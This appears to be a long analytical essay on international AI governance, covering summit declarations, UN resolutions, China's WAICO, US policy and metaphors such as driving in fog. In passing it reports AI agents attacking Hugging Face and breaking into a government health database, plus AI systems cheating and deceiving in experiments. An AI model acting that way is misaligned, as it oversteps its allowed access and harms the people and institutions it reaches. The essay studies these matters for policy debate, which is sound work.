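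Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was there to discuss opportunity, not safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restrictions would favour established companies over new ones. He acknowledged that some safety concerns would remain, but said "focus matters".

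Vance argued that safety competes with progress for attention and investment, not that safe systems are technically less capable, so the research on alignment taxes hardly bears on his speech. The evidence on small firms gives some support to his point about established companies, but much weaker support for leaving frontier developers alone, since they are the established companies.

Four months later the United States and Britain both joined a G7 statement on AI and prosperity. The leaders said they had to promote the adoption of secure, responsible and trustworthy AI to benefit from it, and most of their plans concerned its use by governments and small businesses. They now treated safety as a quality of the products they wanted people to adopt, and the US administration, which had refused to sign in Paris, evidently found this acceptable.

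The United States also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit a day earlier that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Common Dreams (2026), which reported the remark, expected the United States to stay out of the declaration. But the Indian hosts were openly trying to maximise the number of signatures, and the text relied on voluntary measures, so a government could endorse secure and trustworthy AI without contradicting its rejection of global governance.

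The number of endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but the hosts also invited many more countries to the later summits. The increase is therefore weak evidence for the common criticism that governments used vaguer language to win signatures. The refusals are better evidence of the wording's effect, because China, Britain and the United States each declined at least one text that praised both safety and progress. Praising both was not enough by itself to win agreement.

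### Two General Assembly resolutions

The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. Both passed without a vote, and neither is binding.

The United States drafted the first, resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted in March. Its title refers to "seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. Member states agreed that such systems could speed up progress towards the UN's 17 development goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. The resolution covers only non-military uses, so it leaves out some of the uses where rival states would find it hardest to put safety first.

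The resolution's link to development can support two different priorities, and the resolution gives no test for choosing between them. A health ministry might decide to test a diagnostic system thoroughly before buying it, because an unsafe one won't improve anyone's health. Or it might decide to buy quickly, because delay leads to deaths and the supplier already calls the system trustworthy.

China led the second, resolution 78/311, in July. It is about capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, computing power or institutions to develop, use and govern AI. Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, says over 140 countries supported it. Capacity-building can serve safety directly, because a government needs people who can test a model before it can refuse one based on test results. The same training also produces engineers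 who build more capable systems, so safety and capability grow together here, at least in a country that starts with little of either.

The United States and China did not block each other's resolutions, even though the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips that same year. This was probably possible because neither resolution required a leading developer to slow down or hand anything over.

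### China's pairing of development and security

Chinese officials have used much the same formula since October 2023, when the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) urged all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official English translations use both, so a Chinese statement about "AI security" may concern anything from a cyberattack to loss of human control.

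The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI an "international public good" and states that only global solidarity can realise its potential while keeping it safe. In August 2026 the ministry compared development and security to the two wings of a bird and added, "When security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development."

That last sentence goes further than "equal emphasis", because if there can be no development without security, then security should take priority when the two conflict, at least up to some minimum. The image of the bird doesn't settle which should take priority, because it assumes that development and security never compete for the same resources.

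President Xi Jinping was more specific about the danger in July 2026, when he called for constant work to "forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, collects this and similar statements as evidence that China is willing to coordinate. The statements show that senior officials will talk about loss of control in public, which makes it harder to argue that Beijing has no interest in the subject. But a selection of encouraging quotations can't show what China would give up in a negotiation.

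Xi also has an economic reason for denying that safety and progress conflict. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), he opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. The United States has justified its limits on chip exports by national security, so his argument also supports lifting them. American officials disagree with his view that security requires sharing the technology and think it requires withholding the most advanced chips, but they too can say that they want AI to be both safe and advanced.

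Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, gives a fuller version of the Chinese case. She describes two levels of concern in China. The first is the risk from present applications in finance, health care and city management, which the government handles with regulations meant to balance innovation against risk. The second is the risk from future AI, which needs international cooperation. She adds geopolitical interference as a third level. She argues that American companies lead in the most advanced models and China leads in applying AI to the physical economy, so combining these strengths would be the best path to safe and responsible use.

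Her reason for treating rivalry as a safety problem is plausible. In 2019 she told the former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger that machines would be more likely to "gain the upper hand" if countries used advanced AI against each other. In the race models, enmity also leads competitors to cut corners on safety. But those models don't show that giving a rival better chips would reduce the danger. If the chips helped the rival catch up with the leader, the close race could make both less careful.

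Fu's defence of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, is an example of the argument that safety and progress support each other. She says that openness spreads the benefits of AI and lets people find safety flaws sooner. Yoshua Bengio, who sat on a panel with her in Paris, agreed that openness makes problems easier to identify but worried about misuse. Both can be right about the same model, since finding a flaw doesn't repair the copies people have already downloaded. The benefit Fu describes is therefore greatest for models that can't do much harm.

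Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, develop the pairing into a plan for institutions. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, led the study for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, with contributors from Chinese technology companies and from universities in several countries. They want a system centred on the United Nations, with four tasks: ensuring safety, including countries at different levels of development, making responsibilities clear, and overcoming geopolitical divisions. They describe these tasks as mutually reinforcing but rank safety first, as the "foremost objective", and say inclusiveness makes the system fair enough for countries to join.

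Their ranking is more informative than "equal emphasis" because it implies that a measure should be rejected if it spreads AI more widely but seriously weakens safety. They also explain clearly why countries need each other. Models and data cross borders, so every country is exposed to the risks and none can contain them with its own rules alone.

Some of Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is weaker. They cite a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which recorded about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024. The monitor finds incidents through news reports, so part of the rise must come from wider use of AI and greater press interest. They also say that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may harm the countries that impose them. Even if that is true, the controls could still slow China, which is what their American supporters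 mostly hope for.

Governments look for models in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines inspections with technical assistance, the UN's climate panel assesses scientific evidence, the World Trade Organization settles disputes, and the World Health Organization coordinates epidemic reporting. Because these jobs are so different, a country could welcome an AI equivalent of the climate panel, which would publish reports, but refuse an equivalent of the nuclear agency, whose inspectors would enter its laboratories.

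### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a new international body for AI in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of this body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO's purpose is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

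WAICO's planned work is mostly about access and compatibility. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. One of WAICO's objectives is to promote safe and ethical AI, but the listed functions do not include inspecting laboratories or stopping releases. Common standards could help safety if they included good tests. They would also help Chinese companies sell compatible products to members.

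At the conference that followed the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). That is 1,000 places a year for well over 100 countries, or fewer than ten per country each year. Ten trained officials could help a small regulator considerably, but the offer is small compared with the gap it is meant to narrow.

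The organisation's relation to the United Nations is awkward: its founding agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter, but China Economic Review describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called the body a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. Only a minority of states has joined, so the body can't provide that seat by itself, however open its membership is.

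By November, 38 countries had signed the agreement and China had become the first to ratify it, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). Russia accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Members held a first meeting in Beijing. China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join before that month's Asia-Pacific summit, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. WAICO is now well past the proposal stage, but it has no record yet to show whether it makes any AI system safer.

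### The American objection to global governance

The Trump administration objects to international bodies having authority over AI, though it doesn't reject safety as an aim. Kratsios said in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control". Other officials cite competition with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

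Bessent treats capability as a means to safety. His argument could hold for cyber defence, where a stronger model may find flaws before an attacker does. It doesn't cover accidents at the leading laboratories, which would get worse if the effort to stay ahead left less time for testing. It also gives no reason for the leader to refuse international rules that would bind its rivals too. To justify refusing, the administration would also have to argue that rivals would cheat or that the rules would favour them.

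President Trump has also dismissed the most serious risks. In September 2026 he called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see any delay for safety as a loss with no benefit, even if they agree with others about how long the delay would be.

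At home, the administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Its executive order of June 2026 asked companies for early access to new models, and in September it reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. Such arrangements can work quickly because they don't require legislation. They are least useful when a company decides it can't afford to comply, which is the situation binding rules are meant to address.

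### Access and sovereignty

For many developing countries, the most pressing problem is that they may get neither the benefits of AI nor any influence over its risks. Researchers at Fudan University say these countries are held back by poor infrastructure, expensive technology, weak support for local languages, little capacity to govern AI and too small a part in writing international rules. A farmer can't use a model safely or productively if it barely handles their language, so better language support would make it both safer and more useful.

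Sovereignty here means the ability to run and inspect AI systems without depending on a foreign company or government. It appeals to richer countries too. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that every region should have its own computing power and language models, and should be able to audit the systems it uses. A country that relies entirely on an American model can lose access to it overnight. In June 2026, for example, American export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for customers everywhere.

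Iran argued for access in the strongest terms at WAICO's first meeting. In Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, an Iranian official calls for a balance in which technological progress, ethics and deployment don't hinder one another. Another demands fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, and criticises unilateral restrictions. Iran is under heavy sanctions, so it has an obvious interest in this principle. The principle may still be sound, but Iran's interest in it shows why a rule of equal access can't apply to every capability. Giving a country access to a model that translates medical advice is different from giving it access to one that can break into well-protected computer systems, and sometimes the same model does both.

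The demand for access can therefore conflict with safety at the frontier while supporting it almost everywhere else. Governments could reduce the conflict by sharing safety test results or by giving foreign users a restricted version of a model. Neither would satisfy a country that wants to control its own systems, because somebody else would still choose the restrictions.

### The General Assembly debate of September 2026

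AI had become a leading subject at the UN by the autumn of 2026, but agreement had not grown as fast as attention to it. National speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements in the annual debate, up from five speakers four years earlier, according to NYU CIC's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) covers speeches by Guterres and Trump, along with three others. Guterres wanted an international framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight. A week before, he had urged the leading AI countries to exchange information and agree on common guardrails, which he said would build trust. He also saw a case for a full international summit once there had been time to prepare it. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He said his government would encourage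 the technology rather than restrain it, and promised to keep American leadership safe and responsible.

Macron accepted that a race to build frontier models was under way and said that France would take part. He also called for stronger auditing and for cooperation on AI in space, defence and cybersecurity. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attacked a "race with no ethical boundaries" by a handful of companies. He accused them of bypassing the UN and its new scientific panel, and said that failing to regulate them would be unforgivable. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, worried more that AI would deepen inequality. He announced a global AI hub to apply the technology to climate change, health and food security.

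Macron and Lula both wanted oversight, but Lula condemned the AI race and Macron wanted France to join it. Macron's position is coherent if France can build frontier models as carefully as it wants others to. That would probably be difficult, because in the race models another entrant usually adds to the pressure on everyone.

The next day the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which chaired it, argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for international peace. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. These incidents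 did not change the American view of who should have authority. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### What the United States and China agreed

Two days after that meeting, the United States and China announced their own dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House said the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government called these the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but most researchers use the word for systems far beyond human ability. A reader of the White House text could therefore easily think the two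 governments had agreed to discuss something much more specific.

Both accounts present risks and benefits together, as the summit declarations did. The incident channel is more concrete, and it doesn't require the two governments to agree on how safety relates to progress. If a Chinese power station failed because an American company's agent had escaped from a test, both governments would want to know quickly that it was not a deliberate attack, even if they were racing to develop AI as fast as they could.

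Bessent set out modest aims before the leaders met again in November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to prevent misunderstandings. He also warns against illusions about their differences. Test methods are promising for rivals to share because a better test of whether a model will deceive its users needn't reveal how to build a stronger model. Some tests are riskier to share. For example, a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may reveal something about how to build one.

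Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed only that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more but is less precise, since "involved" could mean anything from planning an attack to approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds.

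Xi told Trump that their two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Trump said that both leaders saw at least minimal guardrails as a good thing. *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* recounts that when an interviewer asked what the guardrails would be, he replied that he and Xi had not gone into definitions. Even so, his tone had changed since September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing America's lead.

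It is unclear whether the new dialogue also held its own formal session by the November deadline. Competition continued. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the American Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

### One formula, several policies

Suppose a company has finished a model more capable than any before it, and needs three more months to test whether criminals could use it to attack hospitals. Its government has promised to support both safety and innovation. What should the government do?

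The government could require the company to delay release, and defend this binding safeguard by saying that people won't trust AI after a disaster. China already has binding rules on generative AI and on labelling artificial content, and the framework that Guterres wants could lead to international ones. The government could instead train inspectors and buy computers for hospitals, at home or abroad. Resolution 78/311 and much of WAICO's programme concern this kind of capacity-building, which would leave the release decision with the company. Or the government could ask for the test results and let the company decide. An official could defend this light regulation by saying that the company has its own reasons to be safe, and that delay would give the lead to a less careful rival.

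All three officials could sign the New Delhi declaration, even though they disagree about how likely the attack is, what would be lost in a three-month delay and whether the company's incentives are good enough. A statement that safety and progress support each other doesn't settle any of these disagreements. A text would be more useful if it specified who decides on release and what happens if the tests are unfinished. The companies in Seoul set such a rule for themselves when they promised not to deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds.

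The policies can also depend on one another. A ban on unsafe models requires inspectors, because without them the government must take the developer's word about which models are unsafe. Inspectors in turn need a government with the power to act, or a company can release a model even after they find that it endangers the country's hospitals.

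## How are images of uncertainty used to argue for international institutions?

Advocates of international AI governance often compare AI development to driving fast along a road that nobody can see. The comparison is a vivid reminder to slow down or look further ahead, but advocates need separate evidence to show that an international institution is preferable to a national one.

### Fog, brakes and steering wheels

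Yoshua Bengio has used the best-known image several times. At a Montreal conference in 2024, he compared most AI development to driving a winding mountain road in fog that may hide a precipice, according to Lowey's *AI development is like speeding in a car* (2024). He has also argued without the image that governments should follow the precautionary principle, which means guarding against a grave danger before anyone has proved that it is real. His reasons are that nobody knows whether human-level AI is years or decades away and that some possible outcomes are catastrophic.

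Bengio (2025) tells the story at greater length in *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*. A family is driving up a newly built road without signs or guardrails, and they may be the first to use it. If they take a bend too fast, they could land in a ditch or go over a cliff. "We're all in the same car," he writes, though some passengers want to "slam down the gas pedal". Bengio used the analogy again in *Introducing LawZero*. *Addressing the existential risks of AI*, a page by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes a version with "an incredible prize at the top".

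The steering wheel image comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI. He told a Geneva conference in April 2026 that opponents of regulation call unregulated AI the accelerator and regulation the brake. *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They want a very fast car with no steering wheel." *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* (Okic, 2026) reports that he thought a car without a brake was dangerous on a hill, but one without a steering wheel was worse. At least one website credits the line to Bengio, but both of these reports attribute it to Hinton.

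Guterres used a looser image when he told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that "we are barrelling into the unknown", according to The Star's *Call for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026). He added that policy "cannot be built on guesswork". UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026) reports that he called governance guided by science "an accelerator for solutions" and denied that it was a brake on progress.

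Each speaker's choice of car part implies a different relation between safety and speed.

| Part | Who uses it | What it implies about speed |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Opponents of regulation, according to Hinton | Safety means going slower |
| Steering wheel | Hinton | Safety changes the direction and may not affect the speed |
| Headlights | Bengio | Seeing further makes a higher speed safe |
| Guardrails | Bengio and Guterres | A mistake does less damage at any speed |
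| Accelerator | Guterres | Better knowledge speeds up progress |

The steering wheel analogy doesn't establish whether a three-month safety test delays a model by three months, which depends on the test and on what the developer can do in the meantime. Hinton guessed that "maybe one percent" of work on AI goes into making it safer. If he is roughly right, doubling safety work would take only about 1% of the effort away from everything else, which supports his side better than the analogy does.

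The image of headlights shows most clearly how safety could be a condition of progress. A driver should go slowly enough to stop within the distance she can see. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking, a car needs about 31 metres to stop from 54 kilometres an hour and about 70 metres from 90. If she can see only 35 metres ahead, she can safely drive at 54 but not at 90. Headlights that reach 75 metres would let her safely drive at 90.

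For AI, the lamps would be tests that reveal a dangerous ability, and the stopping distance would be the time a developer needs to withdraw the model. The comparison fails for models that anyone can download, because their developers can't withdraw them and would have to find every dangerous ability before release.

### The argument without the car

Stated literally, the argument for international institutions runs roughly as follows:

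1. Nobody can yet see where AI development is dangerous.
2. The dangers threaten every country.
3. No country can map them alone.
4. States therefore need common means of seeing the dangers and steering away from them.

The image of fog only illustrates the first premise. The evidence for it is disagreement among well-informed people. Bengio fears a loss of human control, while Lowey reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun considers the risk a solvable engineering problem. Some of the uncertainty has also been resolved. When Bengio wrote his TIME article in May 2025, his examples of AI systems cheating and deceiving came from controlled experiments. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A government can act on a danger like that without appealing to uncertainty.

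Uncertainty alone doesn't favour caution, since the road hidden by fog may be straight. The case for caution needs a further principle, and *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes that the greater the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. This is reasonable, but taking a risk seriously may mean only that a government pays someone to study it. A costly measure also has to reduce the risk enough to justify the cost.

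The image supplies the second premise, that everyone shares the danger, by putting everyone in the same car. In reality, this is true of only some dangers. A stolen model or an engineered virus can cross any border. Job losses in call centres, which Hinton also warned about, will hit some countries much harder than others, and each government can respond with its own taxes and benefits. An institution justified by shared danger would therefore have a stronger claim to work on cyberattacks than on employment.

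The image doesn't support the third premise, because a driver with good headlights doesn't need other drivers to help her see. Guterres made that claim separately in New Delhi, saying that "no nation can fully grasp its implications on its own" (quoted in Common Dreams). He is plainly right about most countries. In July, he pointed out that the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems are concentrated in a handful of countries and companies (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

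The United States is the hardest case for the premise that no state can see everything. American companies build many of the frontier models, and the US government has asked them for early access. The government still can't see inside Chinese laboratories and knows little about how a model affects schools in Nigeria, so the premise holds. But the United States has the most influence over frontier AI, and it may think it sees enough to act alone.

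The conclusion combines two jobs that governments could easily separate, understanding AI and steering it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that Maas and Villalobos had mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions by 2023 and sorted them into seven kinds of work, including building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies and sharing benefits. Ignorance of the facts is a direct reason to have a scientific body, but a much weaker reason to have an enforcement body, which also needs rules its members accept and a way to catch violators.

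Bengio supports international cooperation, but he has also used the image of fog to argue for measures that one country could adopt without waiting for others. In Montreal he recommended laws on transparency and liability. He told Canadian members of parliament that public policy should invest so that "we see through this fog better", according to openparliament.ca. In TIME he called for a technical project, Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. It could also check the planned actions of other AI systems and block those that were too risky.

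### Rival drivers and the option of staying home

In Montreal, Bengio talked about competition between companies and between countries, but he left it out of the image, which has only one car. If two cars are racing, a driver who slows down may lose, and the race models suggest that this makes both drivers less careful. Brakes on one car then do less good than a rule that applies to the whole road. Bengio made this point directly, saying that without government guardrails, competition would favour people with fewer scruples. Competition therefore strengthens the case for common rules, although it also makes them harder to agree on.

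Bengio's story has one driver, and the passengers are a family who want to arrive together. His text partly contradicts this by saying that the economic rewards await only "some" of them. The owner of an AI company and a call-centre worker could agree about how thick the fog is and still disagree about how fast to drive, since the owner stands to gain a fortune and the worker to lose a job. Most governments can't control the speed either. Guterres called the spread of AI an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent".

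In *From Scientist AI to AGI Mythology*, a post on a developer blog, Sans complains that Bengio never says who built the car or why it is moving. This is partly unfair, because in the same TIME article Bengio blames an "immense" commercial drive to release powerful systems. But a reader who remembers only the image of the road could easily forget that particular companies chose this course and that their investors are funding it. If their incentives are the main problem, liability law or a tax might do more than better knowledge of the risks ahead.

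Bengio wants guardrails along the "dangerous stretches that lie ahead," but guardrails are harder to place on a road nobody has travelled, because builders need to know where the drops are. Governments can write detailed rules for dangers they already understand, such as help with making biological weapons. For unknown dangers they need something more general, such as incident reports or the power to halt a training run.

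Using this image also means assuming that the journey is worth making. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev examine two groups that question this assumption for very different reasons. MIRI fears extinction and wants countries to halt AI development or restrict it severely. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is more concerned with present injustice, and defends people's right to refuse a harmful technology even if it works. A fair version of the image would give the family the option of staying at home, though whether they would be safer there would depend on the background risk.

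### The evidence dilemma

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, described the same problem literally in January 2025, as an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to reduce the risk.

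Describing the uncertainty literally is a better guide to policy than comparing it to driving in fog, because the literal description accounts for the harm from too much caution as well as too little. A family that slows down for a bend that isn't there loses a few minutes, whereas a government that bans a harmless medical system could cause deaths. The literal description also makes clear what a policymaker needs to estimate.

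Suppose that there is a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost 100 units. A precaution costs 2 units and would prevent the disaster 60% of the time if the government acts now. Acting now has an expected cost of

2 + 5% × 40% × 100 = 4

Doing nothing has an expected cost of 5, so acting now is better than never acting. But suppose that the government could wait a year, learn for certain whether the disaster was coming, and pay for the precaution only if it was. Let e be the chance that the late precaution would still work. Waiting then costs

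5% × (2 + (1 − e) × 100)

This is also 4 when e is 22%. The government should wait if the late precaution would work more often than that, and act now if it would work less often. These numbers are invented, but they show that how much a government can still do after it learns the truth matters just as much as a small chance of disaster.

The safety report mentioned two ways to ease the dilemma, neither of which has to be international. Governments and companies can agree in advance on early warning signs that will trigger stronger precautions. They can also require developers to produce evidence of safety before they release a model. The first approach keeps precautions light until there is a reason to strengthen them. The second makes the people who know the model best responsible for showing that it is safe, though they have no accepted way to prove this yet.

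### From unpredictability to three institutions

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman based their case for international institutions on uncertainty about AI. They rejected the comparison with cars because the worst car failures are individual accidents, whereas they saw no obvious limit to the damage AI might do. They also argued that nobody can write a complete set of rules in advance, since AI's uses, risks and rewards are all unpredictable, and that the institutions must therefore be able to change as the technology does. Because some of the harm might be irreversible, they thought developers should have to show that their systems are safe above some reasonable threshold.

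What makes their argument international is a claim about how AI spreads. People can copy a trained model far more easily than a nuclear weapon, so one badly governed country or company could endanger everyone. Bremmer and Suleyman contrast this with climate change, where the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. They call their approach "technoprudentialism", after the work of the international bodies that look for threats to the financial system without trying to stop economic growth. They want at least three institutions:

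- A scientific body would assess AI's risks and forecast its effects, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- China and the United States would try to prevent an arms race and the spread of dangerous systems, perhaps with a third party monitoring advanced chips and data centres.
- A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to crises, and could take down an extremely dangerous model or direct national authorities to do so. Its model is the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators watch for financial crises.

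Uncertainty is the main reason for the scientific body. The arrangement between China and the United States would be useful even if both knew exactly how dangerous AI was, because they would still be rivals. The case for the stability board depends on a further prediction, that AI crises will spread too quickly for governments to handle separately. Anyone who accepts that the future is uncertain could consistently support the scientific body and oppose the other two.

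Governments have so far made more progress on the scientific body than on the other proposed institutions. The UN now has a panel of 40 experts, which The Star compares to the IPCC. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) names Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as the panel's leaders. China and the United States have a dialogue and an incident channel but no joint monitoring of chips, and no international board can take down a model. This pattern fits the strength of the arguments for each institution, but a simpler explanation is that a panel that only writes reports takes no power away from anyone.

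The claim that AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country also creates a problem for Bremmer and Suleyman. If it were strictly true, an agreement that left out one country would be almost worthless. But the claim is probably too strong for frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to train. An agreement among the countries where those companies operate could prevent much of the danger, at least until others caught up.

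### Do metaphors change people's minds?

The comparisons people choose could affect which policies they think of. Someone who thinks of AI as a weapon will tend to look to arms control, and someone who thinks of it as electricity will worry more about who has access. Maas (2023) collects 55 analogies for AI in *AI is like…*, a review of AI metaphors and their role in policy, and warns policymakers against adopting such analogies without examining them. The review doesn't measure how much any of them persuades people.

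Psychologists have tried to measure in other fields whether metaphors change the policies people prefer. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report on crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and others read that it was a virus infecting the city, but both versions gave the same crime figures. Readers of the beast version were more likely than readers of the virus version to want policing and prisons rather than social reform. In the first experiment the gap was a little under 20 percentage points, which is large for a change of a few words.

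Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran four similar experiments that included versions without a metaphor, and found that the metaphors had no effect (*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, 2014). Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about the policies had shifted since the original study, and they found an effect again with updated measures. The effect may be real, but it seems to depend heavily on the wording and on what people already believe.

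On average, metaphors are only slightly more persuasive than literal language. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, combined earlier experiments and found a correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and people's attitudes. That is roughly the difference between persuading 46.5% of an audience and persuading 53.5%. The correlation was highest, at 0.42, when the writer used a single new metaphor for a familiar subject, introduced it early and didn't extend it. Bengio's TIME article meets only some of these conditions. He opens with the fog, but he returns to it several times, and superhuman AI is hardly a familiar subject.

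None of these experiments tested whether the image of a foggy road makes people more willing to support an international body. Even if it does, a small change in public opinion might not affect a government that thinks it is winning a race. The image may do more to draw attention to a subject than to change anyone's mind about it.

### A new and inevitable era

Natorski finds three similar habits of thought in texts that governments have negotiated. The texts describe AI as the start of a new era and as inevitable, and they pair opposites such as risk and opportunity. For example, the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, begins by saying that digital technologies are "dramatically transforming our world". Old rules seem not to apply in a new era, and if AI is inevitable, governments can only shape it or suffer the consequences.

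Guterres offered the same choice in Geneva in July, between "governing by design" and "drifting by default". Like the mountain road image, this leaves out the option of not developing some kinds of AI. Natorski picks quotations to illustrate his three habits but doesn't count how often the habits occur, so his chapter can't show whether governments talk about AI differently from how they once talked about the internet.

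He finds that the same language can support opposite conclusions about institutions. When UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, negotiated its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, all countries faced the same uncertain technology, but some wanted universal cooperation, while Russia and Iran led those who wanted each state to keep control. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four described AI as inevitable and disruptive, and used the uncertainty to justify leadership and government action. A government can therefore respond to uncertainty by funding a national AI programme as easily as by joining an international body.

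### Who gets to define the danger?

A more political criticism is that if nobody knows what the danger is, powerful actors can define it to suit themselves. An associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing makes this criticism in the Inquirer's *AI’s greatest risk* (2025), arguing that scientists can measure the effects of nuclear weapons and climate change, but AI is a "blank canvas". The United States talks about existential risk from frontier models, which makes American companies essential partners in controlling it. Europe talks about ethics and trust, where it has experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

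The charge has some merit. Suleyman was running an AI company when he and Bremmer proposed that such companies should join international agreements, although they also said that states should keep the final veto. Bengio, who compares the uncertainty to fog, now co-chairs the panel that is supposed to reduce it. But the professor goes too far in claiming that people construct the story first and then deduce the technical threats from it. The attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of which story people preferred. National positions are also less stable than the theory suggests, since by September 2026 the American president was calling the existential risk a hoax.

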